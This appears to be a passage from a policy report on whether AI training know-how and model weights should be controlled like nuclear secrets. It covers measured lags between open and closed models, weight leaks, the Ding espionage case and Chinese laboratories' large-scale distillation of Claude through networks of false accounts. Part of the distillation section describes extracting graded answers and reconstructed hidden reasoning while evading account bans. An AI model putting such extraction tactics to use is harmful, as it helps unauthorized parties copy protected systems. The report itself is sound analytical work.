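In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, restricts nuclear know-how even if private citizens create it. The act defines "restricted data" as information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without an official having to classify it, and it stays secret unless the government declassifies it. Someone who discloses it intending to harm the United States can face life in prison.

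The government has used this power over private researchers. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission ended private American work on gas centrifuges, which can enrich uranium. A few years later, KMS Fusion, a Michigan company, wanted to produce energy by compressing fuel with lasers. The commission let the company continue with its own money if it followed secrecy rules.

For an article in *The Progressive*, Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, worked out roughly how the hydrogen bomb functioned from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons factories. The government argued that the article contained restricted data even if every source was open, because the way he had combined the facts was secret. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.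 He would rather risk wrongly restricting speech than make a mistake that could contribute to nuclear war.

The lawsuit drew worldwide attention to the article and gave readers reason to think it was broadly right. In May 1979 a researcher found a detailed weapons report, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeals court ever decided whether the government can classify private ideas from the moment someone has them, so it is uncertain whether a similar law for AI would survive a legal challenge.

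Government control of materials also made nuclear secrecy easier to maintain than AI secrecy would be. The 1946 Act gave the government ownership of nearly all fissile material and the plants that made it, so almost everyone with practical knowledge worked for the government or its contractors. Anyone who learned a secret still needed uranium or plutonium to build a weapon. AI chips are a similar barrier, since most researchers cannot buy enough of them to train a leading model, but companies sell them by the million for ordinary business.

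Nuclear secrecy also had the advantage of starting early. American physicists began holding back papers on fission in 1940, about a year after its discovery, and scientists worked out most details of weapon design in secret laboratories. AI researchers, by contrast, have been publishing the basic methods for years, and China has strong laboratories of its own. A 1950s bomb design is still dangerous, but a training method can become obsolete in a year, so it would often be out of date by the time an agency had spent months classifying it.

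Restricted data also covers a fairly narrow subject, although the part about energy was broad enough to hold back civilian nuclear power until Congress loosened the law in 1954. "Capability research" would be broader still, because the same training improvement can help a model translate Portuguese, find tumours in a scan or break into a computer. A category limited to methods for training models to design dangerous viruses would fit the nuclear precedent better, because few people have an innocent need for those methods and a government could explain the specific harm to a court.

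### Where safety research would fall

Any broad control on capability research would need an exemption for safety research, but the exemption would be hard to define because the two often use the same methods. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed how to train a system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used the technique to make language models follow instructions. In 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. The technique made models safer in some respects and also made ChatGPT commercially possible.

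An exemption based on purpose would let a laboratory describe almost any improvement as safety research, because a more capable model may also make fewer mistakes. If the exemption depended on results instead, it would be narrow, because officials would have to deny it to methods that improved both safety and capability.

The same problem arose with nuclear weapons. American weapons have coded locks that stop unauthorised people from setting them off. According to the *New York Times*, American officials considered giving Pakistan this technology after 2001 but decided against it. A good lock is built deep into the weapon, so explaining it could reveal a lot about the design. The United States provided other help instead, including fences, detection equipment and training for guards.

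Some AI safety work is easy to separate from the methods for building models. An evaluator can report that a model helps with a dangerous task without knowing how the developer trained it, and a company can share a program that monitors an AI agent for signs of sabotage. An exemption could cover such evaluation reports and monitoring programs, along with reports of particular failures to people who can fix them, much as the export rule on intrusion software exempts vulnerability disclosure. New training methods for safety would need closer review, as would some studies of how models work internally, because those studies can suggest better architectures.

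### Models that do the research

AI systems now produce some of the know-how that this report has so far assumed comes from people. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had made one attention kernel up to 32.5 percent faster and had improved another kernel enough to shorten the training of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent.

AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score each attempt, so it suits tasks such as speeding up a kernel. Choosing which problems to study, or judging an idea that takes months to test, is harder to automate. Someone who stole this kind of research model would therefore still benefit from good researchers to direct it.

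Bucy's panel worried more about know-how than about products because know-how lets a country keep improving on its own. A model that can do research weakens that distinction because it is a product that can also generate know-how. Its owner can run thousands of copies to look for better training methods and then use those methods to build a successor. The owner needs chips to test the ideas and train the new model, so controls on computing power would still slow the process.

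Automated research also turns tacit knowledge into files. A human researcher may remember that an idea failed without recording why, but an agent normally leaves a log of its experiments, including the commands it ran and the results. Those logs are useful to colleagues and other agents. They would also be valuable to a thief, who could get years of failed experiments in one download without recruiting anyone who took part.

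Hosted access would complicate the entry drafted above. Suppose a programmer in Shanghai asks an American model to repair a reinforcement-learning program, and the model invents a better recipe. Under today's list, the answer is probably EAR99 and needs no licence in an ordinary commercial case. If BIS controlled such recipes, the provider would have to decide whether the answer was "required" for a model above the threshold, perhaps without knowing what the programmer was training. Limiting how much automated research a customer can run would be easier than classifying each answer. The provider could also keep its strongest research systems for internal use, as Shevlane's idea of structured access would allow.

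If a model can do research, controlling private transfers of its weights would also restrict some of the know-how for building new models. But the exemption for publication would become more important, because under today's rules an American developer could publish the weights without a licence, and anyone with enough chips could use the model to work on the next one.

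## How fast weights and know-how spread in practice

If a rival can soon train an equally good model, stealing the weights saves it only a little time. If it keeps falling behind despite having good models to study, it probably lacks know-how or chips. The evidence comes from test scores, company disclosures, a few experiments, and a few known leaks and thefts.

### How long the best models stay ahead

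Researchers usually measure the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model scored clearly higher. The average lag was four months, compared with three between January 2023 and October 2025. This comparison allows for statistical error in the open model's favour. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months.

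Tests with public questions make open models look better than they are. The essay *How far behind are open models* uses 17 tests to measure how long open models take to pass a given score after a closed model first does. The lag is roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Some developers have probably trained their models on the public questions or on similar ones. Private tests can make open models look worse than they are, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

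The measured lag also depends on the task, as results for GLM-5.2 show. Z.ai released the model in June 2026, when it was probably the strongest open-weight model. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) compared it with closed models on a general index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, used its own evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the source of the British estimate of four to seven months.

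| Tester | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| AISI | 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

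AISI estimates that the long attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on it than on the short tasks, which suggests that open models lag further on long tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and none include active defenders.

It is hard to say whether the lag is growing. AISI found that the lag in hacking ability had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025. But in October 2026 Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models*, using different tests, put it at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a newer model. The best open models are mostly Chinese, so these figures also roughly measure the gap between American and Chinese laboratories.

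The leading American companies are much closer to one another. Between 19 February and 23 April 2026, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each released a model that scored between 155 and 160 on Epoch's index, with overlapping margins of error. As far as anyone knows, none of them had the others' weights. They had plenty of chips, and either shared much of the same know-how or discovered it separately.

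### From o1 to R1, and since

OpenAI previewed o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the method and hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later, on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. Four days after that, a group at Berkeley reproduced this kind of reasoning on a small scale, on a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing.

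If DeepSeek's own account is right, it needed little more than the knowledge that the approach worked. In documents that *Nature* published with the R1 paper in September 2025, the company denied copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained some of those models' answers. In a February 2026 memo to Congress, however, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to hide this (Taipei Times, 2026).

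Rivals caught up faster still in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made unusually large gains in hacking ability. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Mythos Preview completed a British simulated attack in three of ten tries and GPT-5.5 in two. Ten tries are too few to show which model is better. The models appeared within weeks of each other, too soon for either company to have copied the other's finished model, so both companies had probably been working on similar methods for some time.

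Open models took longer to follow. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would match the April gains. GLM-5.3 was available by 21 August, and Epoch put its lag at 6 to 7 months. If Epoch counted that lag from the model's release, GLM-5.3 had reached only the level of early 2026, before the April gains.

Matching a test score is also easier than making a useful product. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow. The claim about R1 is surely too strong, but it is a reason to doubt that Chinese laboratories had really caught up in January 2025, when the measured lag was at its smallest.

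### Distillation on an industrial scale

Some of this catching up relies on the closed models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but resellers there run networks of false accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 accounts at once. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories, which the company identified from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. By September it was accusing seven laboratories, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

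| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba, a single operation | 151 million | September 2026 |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap, and the totals don't measure how much each laboratory gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain far less text than the 14.8 trillion tokens it used to train its V3 base model. But DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to teach R1's style of reasoning to smaller models, so 150,000 good ones could make a difference late in training.

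Besides collecting Claude's answers, DeepSeek had it grade other answers to produce the scores that reinforcement learning needs. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which partly replaces the reasoning that companies hide. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

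In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further than Anthropic had. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Little published evidence supports this, and some of the dates do not fit. The advisory says DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but its list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model listed, appeared a month after R1. DeepSeek could have used these models only for later versions.

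The advisory also states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for a few days in June 2026 and again from 1 July, and Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights at the end of July. Moonshot could have added Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but it must have done most of the work on K3 without them.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations. It supports chip controls and argues that Chinese progress looks like a failure of those controls only because people don't see the distillation. Anthropic is right that a laboratory needs chips to train on the answers it collects. But a laboratory that can turn millions of answers into a strong model within weeks also has considerable know-how of its own.

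Blocking accounts will not stop all distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct campaigns may be fairly easy to stop, but laboratories can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Those people may be ordinary customers.

### How much ability the answers carry

Distillation can pass on a narrow skill very well and leave others almost unchanged. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using only the text of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat. The best method raised its scores on four mathematics competitions by 21 to 41 points, but raised its scores on graduate-level science, health questions and instruction following by less than two. It already scored above 80 on the last two, but only 36 on science, where it had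 plenty of room to improve.

A student model learns more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training a 3-billion-weight Llama model on school mathematics. The model got 3 percent of problems right after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52 to 55 percent after training on worked solutions from commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On harder problems, the worked solutions raised its score only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16. A weak student can apparently imitate easy reasoning but not difficult reasoning, so a laboratory's gain depends on how good its own model already is.

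In its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. One copy, trained with DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning method, scored 47 percent on a mathematics competition test. Another, trained on R1's written answers without any reinforcement learning, scored 72.6 percent. For a model of this size, having a strong model's answers helped more than knowing how to train one.

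A copy can also sound more capable than it is. In 2023, Berkeley researchers trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated the results highly, but the models had improved little on tasks that the training answers did not cover. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) also warns that similar-looking answers can make a copy seem to have acquired more of the original's behaviour than it has. All these experiments used small models, mostly with a few billion weights. A company with a model a hundred times larger and millions of exchanges would probably gain more, but no laboratory has published a test of how much.

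### Do better methods need large computers?

Epoch estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. This suggests that know-how is very valuable, though the estimate combines many kinds of improvement, some of which are worth far more to a company with a lot of chips.

In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. With this included, they could explain a nearly 7,000-fold gain for the largest models, most of it from the transformer.

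Suppose a method makes no difference to a training run of 10²⁰ operations, but its advantage doubles each time the run becomes ten times larger. At 10²⁴ operations, it cuts the computation needed by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. A thief would gain a great deal from this method with a large data centre, but almost nothing with a few chips. However, the largest gain in the MIT study came from the transformer, which Google published for anyone to use, so the study can't be used to work out how much today's secret methods are worth.

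Finding a method takes less computing power than exploiting it. In 2025, Peter Barnett of MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty against superintelligence, estimated that researchers could have developed about half of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with no more than eight H100 chips. His list contains only published innovations, so it may miss secret ones that needed far more computing power.

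Chinese models have also improved faster than Epoch's average rate would predict. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch's index as xAI's Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as many. If the computation needed to reach a given score halved every eight months, the difference would have been less than twofold. Better methods may explain part of the remaining gap, but so might distillation, training aimed at public tests, or an inefficient training run at xAI. The estimate for Grok 4 is also speculative.

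### Leaked weights

In the best-known leak of weights, somebody posted those of Meta's LLaMA on an internet forum about a week after Meta announced the model in February 2023. Meta had given the weights only to approved researchers. Programmers soon had the smaller versions running on laptops. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed copy of one of the French company's older models. Both leaks came from people who had permission to use the weights, a risk that a company takes when it sends weights to customers.

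There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a leading closed model. Laboratories may guard their weights well, thieves may have preferred easier methods such as distillation, or victims may not have noticed a theft or not told anyone about it.

The leaked models lost their value quickly. Meta released the stronger Llama 2 for most commercial uses within five months of the LLaMA leak. A copy of GPT-4 stolen in March 2023 would have been worse than a free model by December 2024, when DeepSeek published V3. By Epoch's estimates, V3 took less than a sixth as much computation to train as GPT-4.

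### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January 2026, took know-how instead of weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. He told potential investors in China that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

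On 20 August the trial judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge upheld the seven counts of trade secret theft but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

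In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

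Ding's lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026)). No public evidence shows that anybody built anything with them. Although the documents were detailed, Ding's company was at an early stage and had neither Google's engineers nor factories willing to make its chips. The Bucy panel would have expected little to come of the documents in those circumstances. An established Chinese chip company might have made much better use of them.

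### People who change employers

Most know-how probably moves legally, when researchers change jobs. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 67 percent of OpenAI's hires and 80 percent of Anthropic's were still at the company two years later. Some researchers leave for China. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead research on its AI models, and Yao Shunyu of OpenAI became chief AI scientist at Tencent later that year.

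Weights and chips alone were not enough for Meta to build a model close to the best. In early 2025 it had its own model weights, free access to DeepSeek's, and more chips than almost any other company, but the Llama 4 models it released that April disappointed many developers. That summer Meta hired more than a dozen researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. Its next major model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 and scored within a few points of the best model on Epoch's index. The new staff do not account for all of the improvement, because Meta also spent enormous sums on computing in those months.

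DeepSeek's example suggests that a laboratory can manage without hiring from American rivals. A study from Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had only ever studied and worked in China. About a quarter had spent some time at an American institution. DeepSeek's researchers learned much of what they needed from published research.

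### What laboratories still publish

American laboratories now publish less of that research. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its architecture and how the company had trained it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish papers it considered strategically important. A Stanford-led team scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computation and risks. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the team had also changed the questions and the companies in the sample.

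Meta, once the leading American publisher of weights, released Muse Spark only as a hosted model. But OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Google publishes the weights of its Gemma series. Chinese laboratories have published both weights and detailed papers, which American laboratories also learn from.

The leading laboratories have become much more secretive, which should make stolen know-how more valuable because a rival can no longer find the latest American methods in a paper. The secrecy may also encourage distillation. But the lag between open and closed models has grown only slightly on Epoch's index since 2023.

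### Stealing the model or the method

Suppose that one company steals the weights of the best closed model on the same day that another steals the methods its developer used to train it. The first company can rent chips and use the model within days. It can also distil the model as much as it likes without using false accounts or being noticed. But based on the measured lags, anyone will be able to download an equally good model in roughly 4 to 10 months.

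The second company has nothing to use at first. It needs chips, data, engineers and several months to train a model. If the methods put it a year ahead, they are worth about 2.8 times the computing power at Epoch's rate, so with a tenth of the developer's chips it could train as if it had 28 percent of them. It would keep that advantage for its next model too, until competitors found or bought the same methods.

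As stolen weights age, they lose more of their competitive value than their capacity for harm, because an older model can still be good enough for a criminal. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, which trailed the best closed models by more than half a year, could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

Lack of access to weights does not seem to be the main obstacle for a capable rival. Chinese laboratories matched o1 and many later models without any known theft of weights, and Meta fell behind despite having good weights of its own. But for a group that could never train a large model, a copy of the weights is the only way to have a leading model under its own control.

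Know-how does not look like the only bottleneck either. The method behind o1 spread within months, a strong model's answers helped more than the training method in DeepSeek's Qwen experiment, and Ding's documents led to no known result. Chinese laboratories that publish excellent research are still several months behind, and have worked hard to collect Claude's answers. A shortage of chips could explain much of this, because it limits the size of their models and the number of experiments they can run.

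### What secrecy hides

All these measurements rely on what companies choose to release. If a laboratory uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, a measured lag of four months is really seven. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and other companies hold back strong models too. Chinese laboratories may do the same, which would make the true lag shorter. Epoch thinks its figure probably understates the lag.

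Thefts can stay hidden for a long time. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The company told its staff that April, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported it. The hacker obtained know-how but reportedly did not reach the systems that held the models. Outsiders could not have detected the theft from any rival's test scores.

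Counts of distillation include only the accounts that a company caught, and outsiders cannot inspect what a Chinese laboratory used in training. The spread of training methods is even harder to track. A laboratory that stole a training recipe could release a very similar model to one that worked it out independently, and neither would have any reason to explain how it got the recipe.
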